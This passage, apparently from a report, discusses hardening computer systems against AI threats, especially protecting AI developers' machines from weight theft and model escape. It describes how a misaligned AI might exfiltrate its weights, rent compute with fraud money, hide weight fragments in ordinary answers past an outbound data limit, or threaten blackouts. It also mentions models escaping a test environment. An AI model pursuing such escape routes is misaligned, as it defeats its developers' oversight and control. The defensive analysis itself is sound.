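Even a perfect repair to a program helps only if an attacker would have used one of the program's flaws. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* that most of the serious problems the security company Armadin found in its clients' systems weren't in any notice from a software vendor. A customer who installed every patch those vendors had announced would still have had those problems. One company's clients may not be typical, but the result suggests that counting patches can be a misleading way to measure hardening.

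Attackers often break into networks with stolen passwords. In 2021, criminals entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast, through an old remote-access account. They had a password for the account, which didn't require a second proof of identity. The company shut the pipeline for several days. Closing the account or requiring a second proof would have kept the criminals out, but repairing the company's software would not have. Closing accounts and requiring a second proof both count as hardening because they change the system's configuration. An AI could easily find such accounts if the owner gave it access.

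Hardening helps less against persuasion, because an AI can convince an accountant to transfer money, or a minister to sign an order, without exploiting any flaw in the software. In biology, better-protected laboratory computers might stop an AI from stealing dangerous research, but screening DNA orders and the customers who place them would matter much more.

Physical infrastructure is a mixed case, because attackers can reach its controls through software. Galois reports that in 2026 attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into water infrastructure serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, home to more than five million people. In a project called *High Voltage*, Galois and the company Math, Inc. aim to show that AI can make it practical to verify the old C code that such systems run on. Galois hopes to cut the work from person-years to person-days, and RAND is paying for the trial.

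*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that a later model that had escaped from its developer might find it meaningfully harder to take over if the power grid were hardened beyond what ordinary threats would justify. This is sensible, since an AI that can't cause a blackout has less to threaten people with, but it doesn't imply that the grid is the best place to start. Grid equipment takes years to replace, and by the time a misaligned AI has escaped and is attacking power stations, defences better placed to stop it have already failed.

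An AI would have to copy itself largely through software. It would need to get its weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model) out of its developer's computers, then find other computers to run on. Hardening can obstruct both steps, but it does less to prevent the second, because an AI with money from fraud or honest work could rent computers from a company that might never ask who the customer was.

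### Protecting the AI developers' own computers

The most valuable computers to harden for reducing the danger from later systems are therefore the ones that train and run those systems. A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards or monitoring, and a misaligned model that escapes has to start from the same machines. There are also far fewer of these machines than there are phones, hospitals and websites, and their owners have money, engineers and early access to the best models. So N can be small and u can be close to 1, and the model of leftover flaws gives good results under those conditions.

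Attackers can steal model weights without exploiting software flaws. In 2024 RAND studied how to protect weights and identified 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials among the categories. Others include breaking into the building, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and bribing or threatening staff. Proofs about code help against unauthorised code but do little when an employee is threatened, unless the design prevents any one employee from copying the weights.

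RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed to protect trained models from the most capable governments. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects some of them with data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers would keep each part as simple as possible and formally verify the rules by which the parts communicate. RAND thinks companies could build these data centres now with proven technology.

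A limit on outgoing data shows why simple parts are useful. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a device limits all data leaving the building to one megabit per second, copying the model out would take about three months. The same connection could still carry about 20,000 words of answers every second. The device doesn't have to interpret the data it passes on, so its program could be short enough to prove correct. An AI might hide pieces of its weights in ordinary answers, but it couldn't send them faster than the limit, so people would still have about three months to notice.

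Other projects aim to verify the software that such a building would run. ARIA is paying for Keystone, which *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes as an attempt to prove properties of inference-serving software, the programs that take users' requests and run them through a language model. To save time, these programs process many requests together and reuse work when two requests begin with the same words. A mistake could let one customer see another's data, or let an attacker shut the service down. The project aims to prove that the fast program always gives the same result as a much simpler description of the model. This specification is unusually clear for such a complicated program, but it covers whether the server runs the model faithfully, not whether the model's answers are safe.

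Security experts support work on this infrastructure, but they don't rank formal verification first. Gekker and colleagues surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI first for importance. Protecting models with special hardware while they run came fourth, a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth, and formal verification came ninth. Studying how an AI might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The group is too small to settle the order, but several of the high-ranking items would work even if the software had flaws.

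The main weakness of RAND's design is that it suits finished models better than models still in development. The centres would have fixed software, limited connections and very few staff inside, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials rather than for general use. Researchers training a new model change their software every day and need many kinds of access. A company's most dangerous model is usually the one it is still developing, and the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, not from a finished product. Developers could put a small, verified barrier around a research cluster and leave the software inside it free to change. That would protect less than a fully verified centre, but researchers might accept it.

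A careless company can still run AI systems without hardened software, and a company that trusts a misaligned model may give the model enough authority to do harm without exploiting any vulnerability.

### What hardening could make worse

The search for flaws may spread the skills that attackers need. To build better defensive tools, companies will train models to find vulnerabilities, and they will also publish methods and collect working exploits. Attackers can use all of these. If open models trail closed ones by a few months, attackers will soon have methods that were at first available only to trusted defenders.

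Hardening work can also help attackers, but how much this counts against it depends on what would happen without it. Models learn much of what they need to break software from learning to write it, and companies would train them to program anyway. Refusing to use them for defence would mostly leave the flaws in place. The objection is stronger against training models specifically to write exploits, or releasing a large collection of exploits before owners have installed the patches. It is weakest against writing proofs, because an attacker learns very little from a finished proof, although a failed one can reveal a flaw.

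Hardening can also make people overconfident. Suppose the clinic has two independent layers of protection, and an attacker has a 39% chance of getting through each and a 15% chance of getting through both. The clinic verifies part of one layer, which lowers the attacker's chance of getting through that layer to 20%. If the clinic then drops the other layer to save money, the attacker's overall chance of getting in rises from 15% to 20%.

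The same mistake could be far more serious at an AI developer. A company with a proof that its sandbox is secure may run a model it would otherwise have kept switched off, or dismiss the people who monitor it. The proof could be correct and still not cover a fault in the processor or a password left inside the sandbox. Even with such a proof, developers should therefore decide which models are too dangerous to run by asking what would happen if the sandbox failed.
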